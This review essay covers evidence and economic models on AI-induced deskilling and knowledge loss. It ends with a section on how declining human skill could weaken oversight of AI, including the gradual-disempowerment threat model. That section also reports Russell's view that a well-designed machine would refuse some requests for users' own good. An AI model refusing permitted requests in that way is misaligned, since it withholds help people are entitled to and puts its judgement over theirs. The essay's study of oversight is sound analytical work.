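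Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) made a related argument in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They think doctors may shift their effort when a tool reliably does part of the job, for example from spotting growths to exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling practice with the software off. In reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials.

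A Norwegian study published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the loss remains once the software is gone. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across. Such growths are quicker to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory test.

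| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 earlier examinations) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 percent at the start to 36.3 percent in the last phase, but this increase almost vanished once the researchers allowed for which doctors had done the examinations. The doctors who did most of them in the last phase had found more growths than the others from the start.

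The Norwegian result contradicts the Polish one less directly than it seems to, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may wear off once the software is removed. A temporary effect would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian study was too small to rule out a modest lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

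A third team, Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single clinic for three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that they found no decline in the doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. The team included developers of the AI software, and the good doctors might have improved over three years anyway.

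The colonoscopy studies give little reason to think that a few months of using AI destroys an expert's skill. Hospitals should still be concerned about unexpected software outages, because a doctor who is used to the software may pay less attention without it. Even if the doctor recovers a month later, that doesn't help a patient whose growth was missed during the outage.

### Call centres and breast screening

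The best workplace evidence that people can learn from AI comes from a 2025 study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. The workers' employer introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. Workers could use, edit or ignore the replies it suggested to customers' messages. Those with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled workers improved most, while the most skilled became only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

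The assistant occasionally broke down, which let the researchers measure how workers performed without it. During these outages, workers still dealt with customers faster than they had before the assistant was introduced. The gain was larger for workers who had used the assistant longer and followed its suggestions more closely. If workers had only been copying the suggestions, they should have returned to their old speed when the suggestions stopped.

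The employer did not assign the assistant at random, so some of the gain may have come from workers' growing experience on the job. Speed during an outage is a narrower measure than a quiz on how well someone understands a product. Still, the result shows that people can use an answer-giving tool every day without becoming slower when it is unavailable.

The nature of the work probably helped them learn. The software had learned from the conversations of the firm's best workers, so its suggestions showed beginners how an expert would handle a complaint. Some of this was knowledge that nobody had put in a manual. The same kinds of complaint came up many times, so workers could practise good replies and see from the customer's response whether they had worked. A programmer who has AI write one piece of Trio code gets much less repetition.

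Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The consultants could do much more with the AI, but they did not keep these abilities when they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton", a powered suit that makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

How well people perform with AI often matters more to patients and customers than how well they perform without it. In Sweden, more than 105,000 women took part in a randomized trial of AI in breast screening, and Gommers and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and estimated each woman's risk, and most low-risk scans went to only one radiologist.

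*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and produced no more false alarms. The radiologists with AI also had 44 percent fewer scans to read. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

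The Swedish trial provides far stronger evidence than the Polish study because it was randomized and about 70 times as large, but it didn't measure the same thing, since nobody tested the Swedish radiologists without the software afterwards. Their unassisted skill may have improved because the software showed them cancers they would have missed, or declined because they read little more than half as many scans. Either way, women in the programme received better screening as long as the software worked.

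### From minutes and months to decades

The people in Liu and colleagues' experiments used AI for about ten minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers used it for at most 35. We can't estimate the effect of years of use by multiplying these results by the number of sessions. If every session with a chatbot permanently lowered its user's ability by 0.2 standard deviations, two weeks of daily use would put an average person below more than 99 percent of other people. Nothing like this has happened, so the effect must fade, level off, or consist mostly of missed practice that people can make up later.

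Whether people later learn what they missed depends on what happens after the experiment. A programmer who learned little about Trio in the first hour will use it again if her job requires it. She may then run into an error that AI can't fix and have to learn how the library works, or she may hand every problem to AI for years. Shen and Tamkin studied one such occasion, so their result doesn't establish the effect on her career, which depends on hundreds of them.

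The field studies cover longer periods, but nearly all the professionals in them had learned their job before the software arrived, so the studies provide evidence about deskilling rather than never-skilling. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 examinations beforehand. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with AI later performed better-quality examinations than doctors trained in the usual way. This result is encouraging, but the study covered only six doctors.

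The tools are also changing faster than researchers can study their effects. Shen and Tamkin's participants had to type questions into a chat window and put the answers into their own code. Programmers can now give a whole task to an AI agent, which writes the code, runs it and fixes errors before the programmer sees them. Shen and Tamkin expected such agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did. A ten-year trial of today's tools would have the same problem, because the tools would be out of use by the time it ended.

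Such a trial would also need a comparison group that stayed off AI for ten years. In Shen and Tamkin's pilots, at least a quarter of the comparison group failed to stay off it for even one session. Attrition would also get worse over time. People who found they could no longer work without AI might leave the profession or refuse to take the tests, and the researchers would be left with those who had kept their skills.

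Hospitals could collect better evidence without a formal trial. The Polish clinics had regular days without AI, and most hospitals could schedule some. If they recorded how well each new intake of doctors performed on those days, they would learn within a few years whether doctors who trained with AI find fewer growths than their predecessors did at the same stage. They would have to keep recording until those doctors were training others, which takes ten years or more, to learn whether any loss grows from one generation to the next.

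## Economic models of AI and the passing on of knowledge

Economists have used mathematical models to study two ways a loss of capability might pass from one cohort to the next. People who learn less may add less to the knowledge that everybody shares, and beginners may lose the jobs in which experts would have trained them. Researchers can use the models to work out what conditions this would require and then look for those conditions in real workplaces, but the models can't show that it will happen.

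### Knowledge as a by-product of learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts from the idea that a good decision usually takes both general knowledge and knowledge of the case at hand. A doctor, for example, has to understand how a disease works and find out what is wrong with a particular patient. In the model, knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.

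People make the effort to learn in order to solve their own problems, but what they learn can also help others. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug wants her own system to work again. If she explains the fix on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, thousands of others may benefit while she gains almost nothing. If an AI gives her an accurate fix in a minute instead, she is better off, but she learns less and has nothing to post. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow fell as programmers turned to AI, though this decline doesn't necessarily mean that programmers know less.

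The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely people's shared understanding matches the world. It changes from one period to the next by this rule:

X′ = 1/[Σ² + 1/(X + c)]

Here c is what people's effort adds during the period, and Σ² is how fast knowledge goes out of date as new diseases appear or financial markets change. Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and the stock X and c are both 5. People's effort raises the stock from 5 to 10, changes in the world bring it back down to 5, and the same thing happens every period.

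If people halve their effort because of AI, c drops to 2.5. The stock falls to 4.3 after one period and 4.0 after two, then settles at about 3.9. It stops falling because a smaller stock loses less each period as the world changes. The table shows where the stock settles for other values of c.

| Added each period (c) | Where the stock settles (X) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.9 |
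| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0 |

Even a 90 percent cut in effort, from 5 to 0.5, leaves 40 percent of the original knowledge. A lasting cut in effort therefore causes a limited loss. Knowledge collapses only if effort keeps falling as knowledge falls.

### What it takes for knowledge to collapse

People's effort to learn can keep falling because general knowledge makes learning about a particular case worthwhile. Someone who knows no medicine gains little from studying her own symptoms. When general knowledge declines, the reward for learning falls too, so people make less effort and general knowledge declines further.

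Whether this decline continues to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1 percent fall in the reward cuts effort by about 4 percent.

The number 4 comes from halving X when it is already small. The effort needed to maintain the stock shrinks with the square of X, so maintaining half as much knowledge takes a quarter of the effort. The reward for learning shrinks with the square root of X, so it falls by about 29 percent. The outcome depends on how much effort people still make at the lower reward.

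| Elasticity of effort | Effort people make after X halves | Effort needed to keep X there | What happens to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One half | One quarter | Recovers |
| 4 | One quarter | One quarter | Borderline |
| 6 | One eighth | One quarter | Keeps falling |

When the elasticity is below 4, a community with some general knowledge never gets trapped in a collapse. More accurate AI still reduces the community's knowledge, but that knowledge approaches zero only as the AI's advice approaches perfect accuracy.

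When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. Below a certain accuracy, a community keeps most of its knowledge if it starts with plenty, but loses all of it if it starts with too little. Above that accuracy, every community ends up with no knowledge. A small improvement in the AI's accuracy can therefore cause a community with a fairly high level of knowledge to lose it all, though the decline would take many periods.

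An elasticity of 4 is very high. It means that a 10 percent fall in the reward would make people cut their effort by about a third. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate the real elasticity. Economists usually find that working hours respond much less to changes in pay, though private study is easier to skip than work.

The elasticity probably also varies by field. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, notes that AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it where learning is "sticky", as in professions with compulsory training. A collapse is therefore more likely in personal finance, where nobody has to learn about pensions, than in medicine, where students have to pass anatomy however good the AI is.

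### Limiting the accuracy of AI

In the model, more accurate AI advice improves decisions now but reduces shared knowledge later. The benefit is larger up to a certain level of accuracy, beyond which better AI makes people worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-phase policy. A regulator would first suspend AI advice until people had rebuilt the stock of knowledge, then allow it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy, which the regulator could enforce by adding random noise to the advice. If the stock is still high enough, the suspension is unnecessary.

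The proposal has serious practical problems. Deliberately worse advice would harm the patients who received it, and the calculation includes only average welfare in the very long run, so it leaves out the people who live through the suspension. The regulator would also have to know where collapse begins. In the model, when very many people share their knowledge, the best accuracy is at least 80 percent of the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain. A regulator who aimed for the best level but overestimated it by a quarter could therefore cause the collapse.

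Better sharing of what people learn has no such drawback in the model, since it always raises welfare. But the protection it gives grows slowly with the number of people who share. In very large communities, going from a thousand such people to a million only doubles the AI accuracy that the community can withstand.

Schools and employers can also keep people's effort up without making the advice worse. The guided tutor in the Turkish trial held back correct answers instead of giving less accurate ones. The model can't represent this design because it varies only the AI's accuracy.

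### When AI produces knowledge itself

The basic model assumes that all new general knowledge comes from human effort. By 2026 this was no longer true in mathematics. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists a series of AI results that began in May and led up to OpenAI's release in October of more than 700 results on open problems.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension by adding a fixed amount of AI-generated knowledge to c each period. The stock can then never fall to zero. In the example above, if people contributed nothing and AI added 1 each period, X would settle at 2.7. If AI added 10, X would settle at 6.2, more than people achieved by themselves.

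Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that their main results still hold, because for any given amount of AI-generated knowledge, more accurate advice leaves less knowledge in total. But they treat the quality of AI's advice and the amount it discovers as unrelated, even though the same systems are getting better at both. The total rises if AI's contribution grows by more than people's contribution shrinks, which has probably already happened in parts of mathematics.

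The paper predicts that AI will contribute most where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs, and least where checking is slow or expensive. A new drug takes years to test on patients, and a theory about managing a team may never get a clear test. AI's discoveries in 2026 are therefore good evidence against a collapse of knowledge in mathematics, but weaker evidence against one in medicine or management.

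X also includes only knowledge that people can use when they make decisions. If fewer people learn enough mathematics to follow new proofs, the published literature can grow while X falls. But people may need less general knowledge than the model assumes. A patient who takes the right pill gets better whether or not she understands the disease. If an AI can supply both the general knowledge and the advice on her case, her ignorance harms her much less, as long as the AI is right.

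### What older experts contribute

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it lives for a single period and chooses their effort for the same private reward. Robbins points to anthropological research on grandmothers, who make up a large share of women in every human population studied and use their experience to help younger relatives. Senior doctors, editors and teachers do something similar when they correct mistakes and train successors. They do this because they care about their students and their reputations, and accurate AI advice doesn't weaken those motives.

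In the equation, these experts would add a fixed amount each period, as AI-generated knowledge does. Robbins is right that even a small amount changes the result. If everyone else stopped contributing and older experts added 0.5, a tenth of the original total, X would settle at 2 instead of falling to zero.

But experts start as beginners. If today's beginners stop learning, today's experts can maintain the stock of knowledge for the rest of their careers, perhaps thirty years, and then nobody will be qualified to replace them. The contribution of experts stays constant only if each cohort trains some of the next, a process that models of apprenticeship describe.

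### Ide's model of apprenticeship

Many professionals learn their trade by doing routine work for someone more experienced. A junior banker fills in financial models and watches how a senior colleague turns them into advice. The economist Enrique Ide has studied what happens to the tacit knowledge passed on this way when machines take over the routine work.

In an early version of the research, from 2025, AI let senior workers do more by themselves, so fewer juniors had the chance to learn. Ide roughly calculated that this could lower annual growth in US output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on how much entry-level work AI took over. After thirty years, output per person would be 1.5 to 10 percent lower than it would have been otherwise.

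Ide later changed the argument. In the current version, every beginner still finds a job and learns from an expert, but growth slows because more beginners learn from weaker experts. The paper's summary no longer gives the earlier estimate.

In the current model, two generations work at any time. Each expert needs several novices to do the routine tasks, so the best experts can train the whole next generation, and the weaker ones train nobody. Each novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert who trained them. Average skill rises because each generation learns only from the more skilled experts in the one before, much as in Henrich's model of toolmaking.

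In Ide's numerical illustration, each expert at first needs 1.7 novices, so the best 59 percent of experts train all the novices. After machines take over some of the routine tasks, each expert needs only 1.2 novices, so the best 83 percent of experts are needed to employ them all. Some novices who would have worked for an excellent mentor now work for a mediocre one, and they later pass on mediocre skill to their own novices.

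In Ide's example, output jumps by about 68 percent when the machines arrive, because the machines are more productive than novices and more experts are in business. But growth per generation falls from about 30 percent to 10 percent. By the third generation, output is just below what it would have been without the machines, and the gap widens with each later generation. Ide chose these numbers to show how the model works, not to forecast the effects of AI.

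This loss compounds, unlike the loss from a single cut in effort in the first model. Each generation is still more capable than the last, but the gain is smaller than it could have been.

Experts may automate novices' work even when the long-run loss is larger than the gain. A novice with no savings pays for training by working for low wages, and wages can't go below zero. The best mentors therefore can't charge what their teaching is worth to the novice and to everyone the novice will later train. They compare the machine only with the novice's work, and choose the machine.

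The result depends on experts taking on fewer novices. A lawyer who uses AI to draft documents might handle three times as many cases and hire more juniors in total, so more beginners would learn from the best lawyers. Growth also speeds up in the model if technology creates new work for novices.

The model makes some other strong assumptions. Novices copy their mentor perfectly, long-run growth depends on there being no upper limit to the best experts' skill, and nobody learns from the AI itself. But in the call-centre study, new workers did learn from software that had captured the habits of the best staff, which would make a weak mentor less of a handicap.

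There is some evidence that close contact with experts matters. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues' study of a large American company that closed offices and later called people back. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

### Careers that pay off later

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating junior work can lower output in the long run even if markets work perfectly. In its model, young people choose between a job that needs no experience and a career in which junior work leads to a better-paid senior job. Machines then become slightly cheaper than junior workers.

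Suppose the career pays 33 in its first half and 67 in its second. If machines can do junior work for 10 percent less, junior pay drops to 30. Senior pay rises to about 70, because senior workers now have cheaper help. The total is still about 100, but more of it comes late. For a young person who values 1.50 later the same as 1.00 now, the career's value at the start falls from about 78 to about 77. A few people who would have chosen it take the other job instead. They would have produced more over a lifetime in the career, so output eventually falls.

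The harm takes time to appear. Output rises at first because the economy still has the experienced workers who trained before the machines arrived. These workers also get the higher senior pay without having received the lower junior pay, so any policy that prevented the long-run loss would leave someone worse off.

Long-run output falls only if the machines save little money, because larger savings raise productivity enough to outweigh the loss of experienced workers. When output does fall, it settles at a lower level rather than continuing to decline.

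Asriyan and colleagues checked the model against evidence on industrial robots in the United States. Industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs than others. Their workforces also got older, and the pay gap between young and old workers widened. With realistic savings, the model implies that robots raised total output, though people leaving the labour force cancelled almost all the growth in GDP.

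What holds for robots may not hold for AI, which can already do some of the work of senior staff. In this model, automating only senior tasks has the opposite effect, because it raises junior pay and draws more people into the career.

### New tasks for people to learn from

Ide's model and that of Asriyan and colleagues mostly treat the automation of junior work in isolation. In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) assume that AI takes over existing tasks and also makes it cheaper for firms to create new ones. In their model, workers learn by doing, and faster when there are more tasks that machines haven't taken over.

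How fast workers learn has a large effect on their average skill. In a simplified version of the model, average skill settles at χ/(χ − φ) times a beginner's, where χ is the share of workers who leave and are replaced by beginners each year, and φ is the rate at which the others improve each year. If 3 percent leave each year, the average worker ends up three times as skilled as a beginner when the others improve by 2 percent a year, but only one and a half times as skilled when they improve by 1 percent.

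In one economic model, firms create new tasks faster than they automate old ones when AI is only modestly productive, and skill rises. If AI is extremely productive, automation outpaces the creation of new tasks and learning on the job collapses. The collapse follows partly from the model's assumption that the number of tasks is limited, so machines eventually do them all if they become cheap enough.

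In between, the same economy can settle into either high or low skill. When skilled labour is plentiful, it is relatively cheap, so firms automate less and workers keep learning. When it is scarce and expensive, firms automate more and workers learn even less. Firms also automate too much in this range because they ignore the effect on workers' learning, much of which would benefit other employers.

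At the extreme, Afrouzi and colleagues find that even a planner who took full account of learning would let learning collapse, because machines would be so cheap that training people would no longer be worth the cost. That conclusion is based only on what people can consume, so it leaves out the value of skill as a safeguard in case the machines fail or do something nobody wants.

This model's predictions for the near future are less pessimistic than those of Ide's, but AI keeps getting better and cheaper, which moves the economy towards the range where learning collapses. The model doesn't show how close the economy is to that range. To find out, researchers would have to measure both how many new tasks firms are giving to beginners and how many old ones AI has taken over.

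### Entry-level jobs since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on beginners' jobs comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. Using records up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap was 16 percent in an earlier version of the paper.

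The 19 percent is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these jobs have disappeared. If employment of young workers fell by 10 percent in exposed occupations and rose by 11 percent in the others, the gap would be 19 percent. Some of the gap could come from people moving between the groups. A graduate who gives up on software and takes a job in a hospital lowers employment in the exposed occupations and raises it in the others.

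The pattern does suggest that AI contributed to the declines. The first version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that they were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work instead of helping a person do it. It still found declines after leaving out technology companies and jobs that people can do from home.

Critics have suggested that rising interest rates could explain the fall in hiring, and asked whether it began too early for AI to be the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment in general but poorly explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The timing is harder to settle. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, but any decline before ChatGPT's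 release that November must have had another cause.

Studies using other data have produced conflicting results. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 percent relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment was unaffected. Johnston and Makridis found that young American workers gained jobs and pay after AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues think those data may be too coarse to show the losses. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had spread widely and changed people's tasks but had little measurable effect on earnings. AI has likely reduced hiring of beginners in some American occupations, but by how much is uncertain.

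AI may affect beginners more because it replaces codified knowledge, the kind people learn from books. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this in a passage quoted by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Recent graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. If this explanation is right, young people are losing the jobs in which they would have acquired the tacit knowledge that still protects their older colleagues.

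None of these studies measured whether young people became less skilled. In Henrich's model, a fifth fewer beginners would make little difference if thousands remained. In Ide's model, the effect depends on where the beginners who are not hired go and who trains them, which payroll studies have not yet tracked. Those who are hired may also learn faster than before, as the call-centre workers did.

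### Early-career mathematicians

Mathematics offers a closer look at how beginners respond when AI can do the work they are training for. Brandenberger and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) at nearly 60 mostly American institutions. Of the respondents, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

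The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October 2026, and almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October. Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey was informal and spread through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The question also didn't ask how far the probability had fallen, so someone who went from 90 to 85 percent counts the same as someone who has decided to leave.

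Several respondents described the loss of effort that the first model depends on. One now sometimes asks AI to explain an argument in a paper step by step instead of working it out. "I genuinely feel this is making me stupider," this person wrote, adding that each time made it harder to work things out afterwards. Another avoids AI for fear of losing the ability to solve problems, but sees students who use it publish more and expects them to look better to employers. A third said their adviser expected heavy use of AI, which left less time to learn things slowly. Under such pressure, people may put in less effort even if they believe effort is good for them.

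Others had gained from AI. One could understand papers much faster because they no longer had to wait for a meeting with an adviser to ask questions. Another spent less time on small details and more on how the parts of a project fitted together, but expected AI to be better at that too within a year or so. A third compared AI to calculators, saying that calculators never stopped people who wanted to understand mathematics from taking the time to do so.

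In the model of Asriyan and colleagues, young people turn away because the reward comes later. Some of the mathematicians who responded doubted that their careers would bring the reward at all. One worried less about getting a permanent post than about what a mathematician would have to offer in five or ten years.

One respondent proposed that supervisors keep giving doctoral students suitable small projects even when ChatGPT could do them. The respondent's first paper came from tedious calculations that an older student needed, and that student became a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The obstacle to this proposal is cost. Another respondent imagined a university choosing between $2,000 of AI use and a postdoc at $40,000 a year. If the university considers only the theorems produced, it will choose the AI, just as the experts in Ide's model choose the machine.

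## Whether weaker human skill would undermine oversight of AI

Most of these economic models count what people produce or consume. They leave out people's skill at noticing and correcting a machine's errors, which produces nothing while the machine works properly. Oversight means people's ability to judge, correct and stop what an AI system does. If that ability depends on skills that people lose by using AI, they will get worse at supervising AI as they hand it more of their work.

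### Russell's warning about enfeeblement

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known version of this warning in *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimates that more than 100 billion people have lived, and that together they have spent about a trillion years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. Civilization could continue only if each generation learned what the last one knew. Writing things down was not enough, since a book has no effect until someone reads it. Machines can now store knowledge and act on it, so the power stations might keep running even if people stopped learning.

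Russell thinks that once people have no practical reason to pass on what they know, it will be very hard to start again. This could happen without anyone choosing it. One person may see little point in spending years learning what a machine can already do, and if everyone thinks that way, humanity loses its autonomy. Russell calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that make sense for each person ruin something everybody shares. He illustrates the result with E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which a vast machine meets every human need, its users understand it less and less, and nobody can repair it when it starts to break down.

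None of this requires AI to be hostile or badly designed. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) expects a well-designed machine to refuse some requests, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. But he adds that effort is tiring, so people may build machines that are slightly more helpful than is good for them.

Russell's argument is less convincing on how fast people would stop learning. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he says that grades and Nobel prizes exist mostly because societies needed skilled people, and that the habit of rewarding learning might decay quickly once that need is gone. Yet people already reward some skills that have no practical use. Chess champions are still famous, although no human has been able to beat the best programs for many years. That fame reaches only a few hundred players, however, and doesn't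 give millions of other people a reason to learn accounting or anatomy.

Russell thinks the solution has to be cultural. People would have to come to value ability and independence for themselves, which he compares to a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. He admits that this would require reshaping human preferences on a global scale and that we might need superintelligent machines to help. A population that had already lost much of its skill would struggle to judge whether the machines' help was any good.

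### Gradual disempowerment

Russell mostly blames individuals who would rather not make the effort. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put more weight on institutions. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to educate and listen to them. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, even if citizens can still vote.

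On this account, people may lose skill because schools and employers have less reason to pay for training when machines are cheaper. AI systems also do work that is too fast and complicated for people to follow, so institutions use more AI to review it. Each step can make sense for the company or ministry that takes it, and competitors who refuse may fall behind.

Loss of skill is only part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. A highly educated population could still lose its influence if no employer needed its labour and no government needed its taxes. Preserving skills would therefore not be enough to prevent that loss of influence, though people without those skills would find it harder to notice what was happening and organize against it.

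*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios in which people slowly lose influence assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection is fair, because building AI takes chip factories, power grids and stable governments. If AI damaged those institutions badly enough, its own progress would probably slow. But people could keep losing skill even if the institutions worked well, so the objection is weaker against that part of the argument.

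### The paradox of supervision

Some people who build AI have noticed the problem in their own work. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that they used Claude in about 59 percent of their work. More than half said they could fully hand over to Claude no more than 20 percent of their work. The remaining work needed a person to guide Claude or check its output.

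The study describes a "paradox of supervision": engineers need coding skill to supervise Claude, but may lose that skill by relying on it. One engineer said the loss mattered less for working alone than for using AI safely on important tasks. Another said that engineers fixing a difficult bug used to read documents and code that turned out to be irrelevant, but taught them how the whole system worked. Claude takes them straight to the problem. Programmers who used an AI assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study similarly missed a chance to learn about Trio, because the assistant spared them the errors that taught the others.

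A security engineer said experience helped them recognize that a solution Claude had proposed was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the idea of a very talented junior colleague. Someone with less experience could have read the code and approved it.

Other engineers were not worried. One agreed that their skills were fading but said they could get them back if needed. Another had lost only minor abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third said that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will one day go back to how it was before Claude, which they didn't expect. Several compared the change to earlier ones in programming, such as when people stopped managing a computer's memory by hand and let the programming language do it.

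The engineer who expects to relearn lost skills may be right, but only people who once had those skills can relearn them. One senior engineer said they had learned what a good answer looks like by writing code the hard way, and would worry more if they were early in their career. Relearning also takes time, and supervisors have no reason to start if they don't know anything is wrong.

The comparison with programming languages only partly holds. A compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, follows fixed rules and almost never makes a mistake, so programmers rarely look at what it produces. A request to Claude in English leaves many decisions open, and someone has to check whether Claude made them well. The comparison improves as models become more reliable, and the engineers who made it were using models that are now well over a year old.

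The study didn't test whether anyone at Anthropic became worse at catching errors. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. The study is useful mainly for explaining how people might lose that skill, and for showing that experienced people in the same company disagree about whether the loss matters.

### Does oversight need skill?

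The argument has three premises: oversight requires skill, skill requires practice, and AI removes practice. If all three are true, AI weakens oversight unless people practice some other way.

AI clearly removes some practice, but less than the amount of work it does might suggest. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, so that work did not take away any practice. There is good evidence that pilots need practice to keep their navigation skills, but weaker evidence that experienced endoscopists need it to keep theirs, since they showed no clear lasting loss after their software was removed.

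*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI agents and argues that people who use them lose the vigilance and judgement that oversight requires. Some of its evidence is indirect, such as brain recordings of people who wrote essays with AI, which don't show how well those people would spot a mistake. Its more persuasive point is that people need solid knowledge of a field before they can step in when automation fails, and beginners who rely on agents may never acquire it.

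Oversight can also weaken without anybody losing a skill. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that AI lets people work outside their own field, where they can't judge the results. One Anthropic engineer who normally worked on servers used Claude to build a complicated user interface and said they could never have done it alone. That engineer's skills were intact, and the company's designers could still assess the interface. If the company had laid off its designers because anyone could now make an interface, it would have lost its oversight of interfaces, even though every remaining employee could do more than before.

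Supervisors need to know something, but it's much less obvious that they need to be able to do the work themselves. A person can check that two numbers multiply to give a third without being able to find those two numbers. Anthropic's engineers already choose tasks that are easier to check than to do, and one praised Claude for work "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". The most dramatic case of checking being easier than doing came from mathematics in November 2026.

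### Checking a proof nobody could read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely linked to how prime numbers are distributed. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of one half. Mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 160 years.

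On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a proof checker can verify every step. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day of the year, would need about 16 years to finish it. The communities certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks.

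A proof checker can do this because checking a proof takes no insight. Its core is a fairly small program that tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how strange the strategy is. Nobody had to follow the 17 million lines, find the key idea, or trust Claude or Anthropic.

Human referees have struggled with far shorter proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of referees worked on it for years and could say only that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales and a team later removed the doubt by checking the proof with proof-checking software.

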